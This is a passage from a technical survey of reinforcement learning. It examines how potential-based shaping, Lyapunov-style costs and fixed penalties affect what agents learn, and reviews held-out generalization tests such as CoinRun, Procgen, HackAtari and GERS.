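This happens because, if all action values start at Q₀, the first update after trying an action raises its value only if the shaped reward is greater than (1 − γ)Q₀. In the corridor with Q₀ = 1, this threshold is 0.1. The correct move earns 0, so its value falls and the agent switches to a move it hasn't tried. With Q₀ = −2, the threshold is −0.2. The wrong move earns −0.171, so its value rises and the agent tends to repeat it. Given enough time, the agent corrects both errors, but a large grid contains many of them.

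Müller and Kudenko address this by adding a constant to the potential everywhere except in terminal states. This doesn't change how policies rank, but it shifts the shaped reward by the same amount on every step that doesn't end the episode, so the designer can align the rewards with the threshold. In a grid that rewarded only reaching the goal, only runs with the matching constant learned the best route within 250,000 steps. They saw a similar pattern with a deep network in Mountain Car, where a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill and loses 1 point per step. Of the constants they tried, the one that offset this loss gave the best policies.

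The constant has to be removed at the end of the episode, and the whole adjustment falls on the last step's reward. Müller and Kudenko also set the potential to 0 when an episode runs out of time, which makes the cancellation exact but applies the same adjustment at the timeout. In a grid with a reward of −1 per step, the agent in some of their runs kept returning to the square where an earlier episode had timed out. In the other runs, it learned very quickly.

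Discounting causes a further problem in long tasks. In a corridor of 200 cells with Φ(s) = s/200 and γ = 0.99, a step to the right from any cell beyond number 99 earns a negative shaping reward, because the discount on the potential outweighs the gain. A step to the left earns even less, so the best policy is unaffected. But a learner that compares a step it has tried with one it hasn't may still misjudge which is better.

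Khabibullaev and Dandekar's experiments show how large such effects can be. Their agent crosses a small grid between opposite corners. A line of lava with a single opening lies in between, at a new position in every episode, and touching the lava ends the episode with no reward. They trained PPO agents without memory, ten runs for each version of the reward, and changed nothing else. One potential used the straight-line distance to the goal, and another used the length of the shortest safe path. A third version rewarded straight-line progress but never penalized moving back, like the bicycle's reward. All tests used the task reward alone.

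| Reward in training | Final success rate | Episodes ending in lava, first 500,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 76% | 23% |
| Straight-line potential | 61% | 53% |
| Shortest-path potential | 93% | 29% |
| Progress bonus without charge | 0% | 8% |

These results are for an agent that sees a 7 × 7 area. Results with the straight-line potential did not differ clearly from those without shaping. The shortest-path potential helped because the agent's main difficulty was finding the opening. Agents with the progress bonus moved in loops and died less often, presumably because they didn't get near the goal.

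The potential's value at the end of an episode explains the deaths. When the potential Φ is minus the distance to the goal, it is negative in every state before the goal, but the rule sets it to 0 when the episode ends, even in lava. Halfway along the route, stepping into lava therefore earns a shaping reward of about +0.5, while the best step towards the goal earns about +0.12. Dying and succeeding earn the same total shaping reward over the whole episode, so dying is never optimal, but an agent early in training hasn't yet learned this.

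Even the better potential, based on the shortest path, was not reliably better than no shaping. In an easier task, with a wall instead of lava and a 5 × 5 view, all ten runs without shaping learned, but three of the ten with the shortest-path potential never did. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the agents were getting too much reward while they waited, but using a constant to reverse that effect did not stop the loops, and they did not determine the cause.

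The tests used held-out maps, but these maps offer little novelty. A grid with 7 × 7 free squares, fixed corners and one line with one opening allows fewer than 100 layouts. Each run lasted at least 9,000 episodes, so the agents had almost certainly seen nearly all of them. The results therefore show how shaping affects learning, but very little about how it affects transfer.

### An energy function as part of the cost

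Westenbroek and colleagues, whose cart and pole appeared earlier, deliberately change which policy is best. They want a robot to learn from a few seconds or minutes of real data, which is easier when γ is small because the learner only has to predict a short way ahead. But keeping a machine stable requires looking further ahead, so with an ordinary cost and a small γ, the best policy may save effort now and let the machine fall over later.

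Their solution comes from control theory. The energy-like function in their cost is a control Lyapunov function W, which means that in every state except the target some action lowers it. If a policy lowers W at every step, the system settles at the target, so a long-term goal turns into a test that the learner can apply one step at a time. With ℓ for the ordinary cost, Westenbroek and colleagues use

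reshaped cost = ℓ + W(x′) − W(x).

This looks almost like potential-based shaping, but W(x′) has no γ in front of it, so the terms don't fully cancel. Their discounted sum is

−W(x₀) + (1 − γ)[W(x₁) + γW(x₂) + γ²W(x₃) + …].

The first part is a constant, as before. The second is an additional penalty for every step on which the energy remains high, which a policy can reduce by lowering the energy sooner. At γ = 1 this penalty disappears, so the original and reshaped costs have the same best policies. At any smaller γ, the best policy may differ.

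How small can γ be? Let Q(x) be the part of the cost that penalizes the distance of state x from the target. Suppose the best possible total cost from x is at most C_γ times Q(x), and the learned policy's total cost exceeds the best by at most δ times Q(x). Westenbroek and colleagues, specializing an earlier result, show that with the ordinary cost the policy brings the system to the target if

C_γ + δ < 1/(1 − γ).

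To prove this, let V(x) be the policy's total cost from x, so V(x) = ℓ + γV(x′). Rearranging gives γ[V(x′) − V(x)] = (1 − γ)V(x) − ℓ, so V decreases at each step where (1 − γ)V(x) < ℓ. The condition above ensures this because V(x) is at most (C_γ + δ)Q(x) and ℓ is at least Q(x). V itself therefore serves as an energy function.

For the ordinary cost, C_γ is always at least 1, so the condition cannot hold at γ = 0. For the reshaped cost, the condition has the same form, but its constant can be negative. That constant is 0 or less if every state has an action that lowers W by at least the cost of that step. The best policy then stabilizes the system at any γ, even 0, and learned policies can be further from the best policy without losing the guarantee.

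For example, suppose a one-dimensional deviation x from the target grows by half at every step unless a control u counteracts it, so x′ = 1.5x + u. The ordinary cost is x² + u², and W = 3x². Solving for the best policy under each cost gives these results.

| γ | Deviation left after one step, ordinary cost | Deviation left after one step, reshaped cost | Limit on δ, ordinary | Limit on δ, reshaped |
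|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150% | 38% | none allowed | 1.3 |
| 0.6 | 63% | 40% | 0.2 | 2.8 |
| 0.9 | 45% | 41% | 7.4 | 10.4 |
| 1 | 41% | 41% | any finite δ | any finite δ |

At γ = 0, the ordinary cost gives no reason to act, because the current deviation is already there and control costs effort. The reshaped cost removes more than 60% of the deviation in one step. At γ = 0.6, both best policies are stable, but under the ordinary cost a policy only slightly worse than the best already loses its guarantee. (The condition is cautious. A policy that violates it may be stable anyway.)

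A guarantee that tolerates suboptimal policies is useful because a learner with little data usually ends up with one. But the limit on δ has to hold in every state the guarantee covers, including states the robot hasn't visited, and training gives no direct evidence about those.

### What it achieved on real machines

Westenbroek and colleagues set γ to 0 for their tests on a physical A1, a four-legged robot whose conventional controller tracked the desired speed poorly. They designed W by hand from a much simplified model of the robot and trained a small network to correct the controller. Five minutes of data, collected in thirty ten-second runs, improved the tracking considerably. When the robot carried a third of its own weight, one minute of data cut the tracking error by about two-thirds. In simulation, training on the speed task with the reshaped cost took about 2,000 steps to reach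 a level that training with the ordinary cost first reached after about 24,000.

Designing W by hand was too hard for the cart and pole, so they first trained a policy in simulation, with γ = 0.999, on more than four hours of simulated time. That policy failed on the real cart, but its value network had learned an estimate of how costly each state is, and they used this estimate as W for a second round of learning on the real machine. After the ten-second run mentioned earlier, the new policy could swing the pole up and balance it, though not smoothly and not from every starting position. A second run made it reliable, and it then recovered from several pushes.

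This is adaptation, since the policy was learning on the new system. The results give no evidence that a policy trained with W would have handled the real cart without the extra data. The energy function W was the main thing that transferred from the simulator, and this works only as long as W remains roughly valid for the new system. In simulation, the method still worked when Westenbroek and colleagues tripled the cart's mass and friction and made the pendulum 25% longer and heavier. It failed when they halved the pendulum's length and mass, possibly, they think, because the pendulum has no motor of its own.

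The benefit also declines gradually as W gets worse. Another simulated test used a W designed for a pendulum with unlimited motor power, but restricted the motor. With a loose restriction, the learner needed 5 rounds of training instead of 92. With a tight restriction, which forces the pendulum to swing back and forth before it can rise, the learner needed 198 rounds instead of 389, and also needed a larger γ.

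### A stronger guarantee, for the best policy

Olkin, Compton and Ames (2026), in *Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a different cost that several recent humanoid robots have used. It charges for the energy itself and adds a penalty when the energy doesn't fall fast enough:

cost = βV(x) + ρ·max(0, V(x′) − V(x) + λV(x)).

Here V is the control Lyapunov function (W above), β and ρ are weights, and λ is the fraction by which V should fall at every step. If some controller can achieve that rate and the system starts close enough to the target, the best policy for this cost brings it there exponentially fast at any discount factor below 1. With λ = 0.1, a discount factor of 0.9 and V proportional to the squared deviation, their formula guarantees that after 50 steps the deviation is at most about 16% of its starting value. Before then, the deviation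 may temporarily more than double.

Before training with this cost, practitioners limit how large its terms can get and add a penalty for effort. Olkin and colleagues prove exponential stability for this version too, but under stricter conditions, one of which bounds the system's initial energy. When the energy is very high, the reward is almost flat, so the agent gains little by reducing the energy. The guarantee is therefore weakest far from the target, where an unfamiliar situation might well put the robot.

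They also prove two robustness results. If a bounded disturbance acts on the system at every step, the best policy keeps the system within a distance of the target that depends on the size of the disturbance. The same is true of a learned policy whose actions always stay within a fixed distance of the best policy's actions. This covers a modest error in the model of the robot, such as a slightly wrong mass.

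The second result assumes that the network still acts almost like the best policy in a new situation, which is what one would most like to know. Olkin and colleagues say that they did not analyse neural networks or the randomness of training. They checked the formula on a policy trained with PPO for a very simple system, and it held for 2,000 sampled starting states. They also trained a model of the G1 humanoid to walk, and it settled into its gait from standing. The theorem doesn't cover walking, because it is about reaching a single state and doesn't account for the impacts of the feet.

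### A fixed price for damage

Lyapunov terms steer an agent towards a target, while many penalties are meant to stop it from doing harm on the way. The penalized reward is usually r − λc, where r is the task reward, c is the cost of an action, such as one that causes a collision, and λ is a fixed weight that the designer chooses (unrelated to the λ above).

A penalty like this has to change the best policy to be useful. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tried to discourage their agents from going near lava with a potential-based term that lowered the potential of the squares next to it, but this made no detectable difference to learning. The agent recovers the penalty for approaching the lava when it moves away, or when it falls in, since the potential at the end is 0. The only opening was also in the line of lava, so the term penalized agents for using it.

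With a genuine penalty, the outcome in a new level depends on how much the cost there resembles the cost in training. Suppose a shortcut gains 2 points and λ = 10. In the training levels, the shortcut causes an average cost of 0.1, so it is worth 2 − 10 × 0.1 = 1 and the agent learns to take it. In a new level the floor is slippery and the average cost is 0.5, so the shortcut is worth 2 − 10 × 0.5 = −3. The value of λ is still correct, but the agent has to detect that the average cost has risen above 0.2, where the shortcut stops being worthwhile.

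Whether it can know that depends on its observations and on the training levels. If slippery floors look wet, and the agent has trained on both wet and dry ones, it can learn to take the shortcut only when the floor is dry. If all the training floors were dry, wetness never affected its return, so training didn't determine how it reacts to a wet floor, and it may take the shortcut as usual.

If the floors look the same, varied training doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose 90% of the training levels have a cost of 0.1 and 10% have a cost of 0.5. The average cost is 0.14, which makes the shortcut worth 0.6 points on average, so the best policy always takes it, even in the levels where it loses 3 points. An agent that could see the difference would average 0.9. An agent with memory might detect that the floor is sliding and turn back, if it can do so before the damage happens.

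The designer could raise λ. At λ = 25, the shortcut is worth −0.5 even at a cost of 0.1, so the agent learns to avoid it and, if the habit carries over, also avoids it in the slippery level. But the agent then loses the shortcut's benefit in every level where it was acceptable at the original λ. A higher λ also protects only against dangers on routes the agent has already learned to avoid. If the new level has a slippery floor on the long way round, where the training levels never had one, the agent still has no reason to expect it.

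## Tests on held-out levels and altered games

Because the reward leaves much of a trained policy's behavior in new situations undetermined, the direct way to find out what it does is to test it there. The experiments in this section mostly leave the training method unchanged and compare scores in familiar and unfamiliar games.

### Memorised mazes

Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018), in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built grid mazes with some objects that added points and others that subtracted them. They adjusted the rewards so that the best possible score in every maze was 2.1. Agents trained on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 mazes and then played new ones from the same generator. These are the results for the simplest type of maze, averaged over the three best agents in each condition.

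| Training mazes | Score in training mazes | New mazes, convolutional network | New mazes, fully connected network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.9 |

The training score is perfect in every row, so it doesn't show which agents can handle a new maze. The two networks also perform differently on new mazes. A convolutional network applies the same filters to every part of the image, so it tends to treat an object the same way wherever it appears. A fully connected network has to learn this separately for each location. The convolutional network's built-in assumption is right for these mazes because an object's value doesn't depend on its location.

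To measure how much the agents could memorise, Zhang and colleagues flipped the sign of each object's reward with probability one half and kept the result fixed for that maze, so what an agent learned about an object in one maze was useless in the next. The agents still scored 2.0 on 1,000 training mazes and about 1.2 on 10,000, compared with roughly −0.1 on new mazes. The networks could therefore have memorised the ordinary mazes too, but they generalised when trained on enough of them.

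Atari researchers had a standard safeguard against memorisation called sticky actions, in which the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of the one it chose. This defeats a program that replays a fixed list of moves, but it did not expose the agents that had memorised ten mazes; only testing on new mazes did. Those agents kept high scores in the ten mazes when a quarter of their actions were sticky, because a network that has learned what to do on each square can carry on from the square where it ends up.

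### How many levels it takes

In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues measured the same effect in CoinRun, a platform game they wrote for the purpose. The agent starts at the far left of a level and gets a reward only if it reaches a coin at the far right without hitting an obstacle. They also tested agents in mazes of up to 25 × 25 squares, where the agent sees only a 9 × 9 area and so needs memory. Each agent trained for 256 million steps, regardless of the number of training levels. The table gives the percentage of levels solved by agents using IMPALA-CNN, a fairly deep convolutional network.

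| Training levels | CoinRun, training | CoinRun, unseen | Mazes, training | Mazes, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 | – | – |
| 1,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 92.1 | 68.1 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 92.9 | 77.8 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 99.2 | 87.5 |
| 64,000 | – | – | 98.6 | 97.7 |
| 128,000 | – | – | 99.1 | 99.1 |
| Unlimited | 98.1 | 98.3 | 98.8 | 99.4 |

In CoinRun the gap closes at around 16,000 levels, and in the mazes it takes about 128,000. Both tests are in-distribution.

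The choice of network also matters a good deal. With 500 training levels, a smaller network of the kind common in Atari research solved 70.5% of unseen CoinRun levels, while IMPALA-CNN solved 80.3%. The smaller network needed between 4,000 and 8,000 levels to match that, so changing the network helped about as much as training on ten times as many levels. Dropout, weight penalties, batch normalization and covering random patches of the image also helped. Replacing some actions with random ones during training, or rewarding a more random policy, helped more than any of these. Zhang and colleagues had found only small benefits from randomness in their mazes, and Cobbe and colleagues expected the effect to vary between games.

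Training on more levels can also improve the training score. In a larger version of CoinRun with several coins per level, agents trained on 100 levels averaged 14.0 points in training and 2.2 on unseen levels. The training score fell to 10.4 with 1,600 levels but rose to 16.0 with unlimited levels, and agents trained on unlimited levels scored almost as well on unseen ones. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to an implicit curriculum, in which skills learned on some levels help with others.

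### Procgen and its 200 levels

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended the experiment to the 16 games of Procgen. Agents overfitted to small training sets in almost all of them and needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap between their scores on training and held-out levels.

Procgen has two standard protocols. The original default is to train on 500 levels in the hard setting for 200 million steps, which took about 24 hours per game on a graphics processor. The 200-level protocol described earlier uses the easy setting and takes about three hours. The levels in the two settings come from different distributions, so their raw scores aren't comparable.

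Raw scores can also flatter an agent. To find out what each game gives away for free, Cobbe and colleagues trained a policy that could not see the screen. In CoinRun it averaged 5 points out of 10. They therefore normalize a score R as

(R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min),

where R_min is the blind policy's score and R_max is approximately the best achievable. A CoinRun agent with 7.5 points gets a normalized score of 0.5.

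In another experiment, agents played the levels in a fixed order, as in many older video games. An agent moved on to the next level when it completed one and started again from the first when it failed. Agents became competent at the first several levels in most games, but almost nothing they had learned carried over when the levels came in random order at test time.

*Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes training on 200 levels as common practice. A NeurIPS competition, documented in *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021), also used Procgen as a benchmark. Later methods, such as the ensemble of Ghosh and colleagues, have raised scores in individual games. But a better score at one fixed number of levels doesn't show how many levels the new method would need to close the gap between training and test performance. That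 requires measuring performance across a range of training-set sizes, which Cobbe and colleagues thought took too much computation to do regularly.

Agents trained on a small set of levels learn some irrelevant details. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses its title phrase for agents that connect reward with image features unrelated to how the game works. It proves that a generalization gap is unavoidable even in a one-step linear control problem if the weights start at random values and gradient descent minimizes the training cost. Held-out levels reveal this mistake only when the irrelevant details differ from level to level. In CoinRun, the coin was always at the far right, so an agent that ran right scored as well on unseen levels as one that looked for the coin, until Langosco and colleagues moved it.

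### Making an Atari game easier

In Atari Pong, the computer opponent moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height. Earlier work had found that trained agents rely on it. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested this by making the opponent stand still after each return.

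HackAtari is a collection of more than 224 variations of 33 Atari games. The games' source code isn't public, so HackAtari changes them by editing the console's memory while they run. In one variation, the opponent freezes while the ball is moving towards the agent. The program reads the ball's direction from the memory cell that holds the ball's horizontal speed, and keeps the opponent still by overwriting the opponent's vertical position with the previous one.

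An agent that does worse in a faster or more crowded Pong may have learned the right skill, but not well enough. That explanation doesn't apply if the altered game demands no more skill than the original, so Blüml and colleagues looked for variations in which people do at least as well as before. They treated a drop in an agent's score on these variations as evidence that it had relied on a shortcut.

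They tested six kinds of agent whose only input is the screen: DQN and three of its relatives (MDQN, C51 and i-DQN), PPO, and IMPALA, which collects experience on many machines at once. All had trained on the original games for 200 million frames, and none could learn during the test. The main comparison covers 32 variations of 17 games (the text gives 30 at one point, but the full list has 32).

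For 15 of the games, people also played one variation each. They practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 with their scores recorded, and then played the altered version for 15. Of the 160 people who finished, 128 remained after exclusions, or eight or nine per game, though one passage gives the total as 134. The table shows average scores for eight of the games before and after the change.

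| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stands still | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Freeway, cars stop | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Boxing, player turns red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball turn red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Seaquest, no enemies | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 | 2,626 → 12,192 |
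| Space Invaders, shields shift three pixels | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

People improved in 13 of the 15 games. IMPALA lost more than half its performance in 10, and the other methods generally did worse. IMPALA outscored the participants in 12 of the original games but in only 5 of the altered ones.

IMPALA's relative robustness is hard to explain. Blüml and colleagues suggest that its learning algorithm and data collection may be responsible. According to the main text, IMPALA also has a more complex network than every other screen-based agent, but the appendix describes PPO with the same type of network. If the appendix is right, the network alone can't explain why PPO collapsed in Pong while IMPALA barely changed.

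Agents that receive objects instead of raw pixels generally lost less performance when the games were altered. One version of PPO saw only white shapes where the objects were. It scored 96 in Boxing both before and after the colour change, and went from 259 to 256 in Breakout. Against the frozen Pong opponent it fell from 19 to 12, while ordinary PPO fell to −15. Agents that turn objects into symbolic features and choose actions with a decision tree lost less than 30% in 9 of the 15 games. The object-based agents still failed under most rule changes, and they scored nothing in Kangaroo without dangers.

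### What the falling scores can and cannot show

The "performance" figures need careful interpretation because they measure the change in an agent's margin over a random agent's score, as a percentage of that margin's original size. In Boxing, people scored below the random agent in both versions, yet their performance is listed as improving by 53%. In Pong, an improvement of 55% means that people lost by 12 points instead of 15. Bowling counts as one of IMPALA's 10 losses, even though the agent's score rose from 45 to 62, because a random agent scores about 90 in the altered version.

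The choice of games also affects the totals. Blüml and colleagues picked the 15 variations for the human study because most agents did badly in them and the researchers expected that people would not. The "10 out of 15" result therefore can't be used to estimate how often an agent fails at an easier game. IMPALA's raw score fell by more than half in 9 of the 15 selected variations, and PPO's in 11. In the 17 others, the numbers are 6 and 7, which is still a lot of failures for changes that mostly look minor to a person.

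A single variation can also give the wrong impression of an agent. When the cars in Freeway stop on the road, IMPALA does better than in the original game and PPO hardly ever gets across. When the cars stop at the edge instead, PPO's score rises from 31 to 39 and IMPALA's falls from 33 to 11.

The comparison with people is uneven too. People already know that a boxer who turns red is still the same boxer. The participants also had 15 minutes to adapt to the altered game, while the agents' networks were frozen, so the study compares human adaptation with zero-shot transfer by agents. All the participants played the original first, and no group played it twice, so some of the human improvement may come from practice. Some participants may also have known what would change. The consent form described the changes as unknown, but the sample information page for Freeway stated that all cars would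 be stopped.

None of this accounts for a fall in score from 99 to −1 when a boxer changes colour. Such a fall may not mean that the agent had learned a shortcut, however. If the altered game is easier than the original, the agent didn't fail because it lacked the skill needed for the new version, but at least three other explanations remain, and different ones fit different games.

The shortcut explanation is convincing in Pong because the experimenters identified a specific cue, and when they broke its connection with the ball, PPO went from winning easily to losing badly.

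In Boxing, the agent had never seen a red player, so training did not determine how the network would respond to one. The agent may have used the old colour to find its player, or the unfamiliar image may have disturbed its calculations in some other way. We can't tell which happened from the score alone.

The result in Kangaroo looks more like a consequence of the scoring than a perceptual shortcut. The player is supposed to climb to her child, but punching monkeys also earns points, and Blüml and colleagues observe that agents prefer it. Fighting monkeys was an excellent way to earn reward in the original game, where PPO scored 13,525 points, more than four times the score of a professional game tester. The altered game removed the opportunity to fight them.

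Three of the six agents scored exactly 0 in the version of Freeway where the cars have stopped. This may be the failure that Ghosh and colleagues described, in which an agent without memory repeats an action that isn't working. In the original game, waiting in front of a car is sensible because the car soon drives on. When the cars have stopped, the screen barely changes, and an agent that sees only the last four frames may wait until time runs out. Blüml and colleagues did not test this explanation, but one way to check it would be to give the agent a longer memory.

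The agents had also trained on one fixed version of each game. In Procgen, agents trained on fixed levels looked competent but had learned almost nothing general, while training on thousands of varied levels closed the gap between training and test performance. HackAtari is strong evidence that a high score in one game implies little about how an agent will do on easy variants of it. It is much weaker evidence about what reinforcement learning can achieve with varied training, though the paper's title suggests a conclusion about deep reinforcement learning agents in general. The altered games run about as fast as the originals, so a researcher could train an agent on some alterations and test it on others. Blüml and colleagues tested only agents trained on the originals, and none of those agents planned with a learned model of the game.

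## Experiments that change only the reward or the cost

An experimenter can test how much a reward term affects behaviour in new situations by training two groups of agents that differ only in that term. The training environments, algorithm and number of steps stay the same, and the experimenter compares the groups' task returns in environments neither has seen. Few experiments do this, because most research on shaping measures how fast an agent learns. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* notes that even the newer methods, which learn the reward automatically, are designed either to match human preferences or to raise performance within the training distribution. Khabibullaev and Dandekar changed only the reward in their lava-maze experiments, but their held-out maps contained almost nothing new.

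*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) is a typical recent example. Agents that learn to predict future costs tend to underestimate them, so the method adds an extra cost that draws on a memory of earlier experience. The paper presents learning curves for simulated robots that navigate around hazards. One comparison replaced the learned extra cost with a constant, and violations were more frequent when the constant was 5 than when it was 3. A larger penalty therefore isn't always safer, even during training. The learning curves can't show what the robots would do in a different kind of environment.

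### Choosing reward terms by their effect elsewhere

*Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* tests the idea most directly, with a method called GERS. The method assumes that a developer can train an agent in only one environment but can get its scores from 25 others, without seeing what happens there. For instance, a company might test a security tool on a copy of a client's private network and learn only the tool's score. GERS uses the scores from the other environments to adjust the reward in the training environment.

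The researchers tested GERS on four standard simulated bodies: a pole on a cart, a one-legged hopper, a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah and a four-legged Ant. The training environment has default physics. For the other environments, the researchers multiplied the mass of the torso and the friction of the floor by factors between 0.1 and 3. (For the pole, they varied mass and gravity.) The shaped reward is

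r + ν₁x₁ + ν₂x₂ + …,

where r is the ordinary reward, the x's are the rescaled components of the state and the action, such as a joint's speed or a motor's torque, and the ν's are weights between −5 and 5. These terms are not potential-based, so they can change which policy is best in the training environment.

An agent first trains for 30 million steps on the ordinary reward. An evolutionary search then proposes 60 sets of weights, and a copy of the agent trains on each resulting shaped reward for another 81,920 steps. Every copy plays four episodes in each of the 25 validation environments and is scored on its ordinary return. The search moves towards the weights that scored best, and the best copy becomes the starting point for the next round. The search runs for up to 100 rounds.

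The final test used 100 new environments with factors from the same range. The researchers compared GERS with the agent from the first stage and with domain randomization, which trained directly on the 25 validation environments plus the default one. The table shows average returns and standard deviations over five runs.

| Task | Plain training | Domain randomization | GERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 527 ± 83 | 907 ± 39 | 927 ± 49 |
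| Hopper | 622 ± 125 | 1,260 ± 298 | 1,674 ± 177 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,563 ± 1,462 | 4,956 ± 1,759 | 3,992 ± 619 |
| Ant | 2,155 ± 456 | 2,741 ± 511 | 2,566 ± 373 |

GERS had a higher average return than plain training in every task, and 2.7 times the return in Hopper. It performed about as well as domain randomization, though GERS agents never trained in the other environments.

None of these differences passed the researchers' significance test, but none could have with five runs per method. There are 252 ways to split ten results into two groups of five, so even if every GERS run beats every plain run, the p-value is 2/252, or 0.0079. The researchers made eight comparisons and therefore required a p-value below 0.05/8, or 0.00625. The p-value was exactly 0.0079 for the pole and the hopper, so every GERS run beat every plain run in both tasks. The evidence is weaker for HalfCheetah and Ant.

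The researchers also tested factors of up to 4.5, beyond the range of the validation environments. The GERS agents still did well in most tasks when one of the two parameters left that range, but their returns fell sharply when both did. A much heavier body on a floor with much more friction is harder to handle than either change alone, and the search had not selected for that combination.

### Shaping or selection?

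A bigger problem is that GERS changes more than the reward. It also trains up to 6,000 copies of the agent and repeatedly keeps the best one. The researchers acknowledge that they did not separate the effects of this selection and shaping.

Selection alone could improve the agent considerably. Suppose 60 copies train on the same unmodified reward, and their returns in the validation environments average 1,000, with a standard deviation of 50 due to chance differences in training. The best copy will typically be about 2.3 standard deviations above the average, at around 1,115. If the score measures a copy's ability accurately, the next round starts from a better agent. Much of the improvement should carry over to the test environments, because they come from the same range as the validation environments.

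Running the same search with the reward unchanged would settle this, and the researchers recommend doing so in future work. Plain training is too weak a control because it gets no information about heavier bodies or more slippery floors, whereas GERS gets a score from 25 such environments in every round.

The search may not have found one particular reward that transfers well, since its proposed weights were still widely scattered at the end and showed no sign of converging. The researchers attribute this to the short training of each copy, which makes the ranking of the weights unreliable. Longer training might fix the ranking but could also make the agents overfit to the default environment again. Training new agents from scratch on the final weights would show whether the search improved the reward itself or only the policy that survived it.

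The form of the extra terms matters too. An ordinary energy penalty increases with motor effort in either direction, usually with its square. A linear term that penalizes pushing a joint one way rewards pushing it the other way. So even if shaping turns out to have caused the gains, we couldn't infer much from them about the energy and smoothness penalties that designers normally use.

### Adding the distance bonus later

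A designer can also keep the reward terms fixed and change when they apply. In *From Sparse to Dense*, Park, Yang and colleagues (2025) started with a reward for reaching the goal and later added a bonus for getting closer to it. They compared this with giving the bonus throughout, never giving it, and giving it only at the start. They proposed that an agent without a bonus explores more widely and builds a better basis for later learning, much as toddlers roam before they pursue specific goals.

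Park and colleagues ran two tests in which agents faced something new. In the first, an agent in a square room had to walk to whichever of two objects was correct. It trained with three wall textures and then faced three others. Agents that received the bonus later in training did best with the new textures, but the paper reports this result only as learning curves.

The second test used a cross-shaped Minecraft maze with three possible goals and a curtain that hid them from the centre. Agents trained on two of the goals and were evaluated on all three. These are the scores for two of the goals, from training runs of 10 million steps.

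| When the agent received the distance bonus | Goal 1 | Goal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 57.8 | 57.3 |
| Throughout | 69.5 | 57.5 |
| After 1 million steps | 69.7 | 63.6 |
| After 2 million steps | 77.2 | 62.9 |
| After 3 million steps | 75.4 | 57.6 |
| Only at the start (three versions) | 52.0 to 57.3 | 54.5 to 57.3 |

At the best switching time, a late bonus beat a constant one by about 8 points for goal 1 and 6 points for goal 2. At the worst switching time, the advantage was 0.2 points or less. The best time differed between the goals, so a designer choosing it before seeing the new goal could not count on the larger gain. Removing the bonus partway through was no better than never giving it.

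The paper doesn't make clear whether each score covers only runs in which that goal was new to the agent. The novelty was also mild, because blocks of cake marked the goal wherever it was. An agent that had learned to look for cake could have reached the goal without any new behaviour, as long as it searched an unfamiliar corridor.

Park and colleagues explain their results by the shape of the loss function around the trained network. If small changes to the weights barely increase the loss, the network is in a "wide minimum", which some earlier research associates with better generalization. The evidence for this is weak. They measured the width in three control tasks without a held-out condition, not in the maze or the room with new walls. In one of those tasks, which required a robot arm to reach a target, the agents that lost the bonus partway through training never succeeded, even though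 they had wider minima than the agents that gained it.

The experiment may also have changed the best policy. The paper describes the bonus as potential-based, but according to its appendix, agents in the room with the two objects received 5 points for coming within 100 units of the correct one. The appendix mentions no matching penalty for moving away.

### Staying out of unfamiliar states

Sometimes an agent's own mistakes lead it into new situations. *Learning to Stabilize Online Reinforcement Learning in Unbounded State Spaces* (Pavse, Zurek and colleagues, 2024) studies a server that must choose which of two queues to serve as jobs keep arriving. The cost at each step is the total number of jobs waiting, and the agent learns during a single run that never resets. If it serves an empty queue too often, the other queue grows without limit, and a network trained on queues of 10 jobs then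 has to choose actions for queues of 10,000.

They used a cost like that of Westenbroek and colleagues, with an energy-like function ℓ whose change from step to step they add to the ordinary cost. In most versions, ℓ is the sum of the queue lengths raised to some power. As in potential-based shaping, the added terms cancel over T steps except at the start and end, so

average shaped cost = average cost + the long-run limit of (final ℓ)/T.

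If the queues stay short, the last term goes to 0 as T grows. Pavse and colleagues prove that in this undiscounted setting, the optimal policies stay the same as long as ℓ remains bounded on average under every optimal policy.

The shaping helps by making mistakes easier to detect. Suppose 100 jobs are waiting in one queue. The ordinary cost is 101 if another job arrives and 99 if the server finishes one, which is a small difference for a noisy learner to detect. If ℓ is the square of the queue length, the shaping adds 201 to the cost when a job arrives and subtracts 199 when one is finished.

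Without shaping, the PPO agent chose an empty queue in about 40% of its actions. With shaping based on the squared queue lengths, it soon stopped doing this, and after 100,000 steps the two queues together held at most 20 jobs with 95% probability. Unshaped PPO was unstable in all six queueing problems. The full method was better than or close to a strong conventional rule in four of them, even though that rule used advance knowledge of how the system worked. Every method failed in the most heavily loaded problem.

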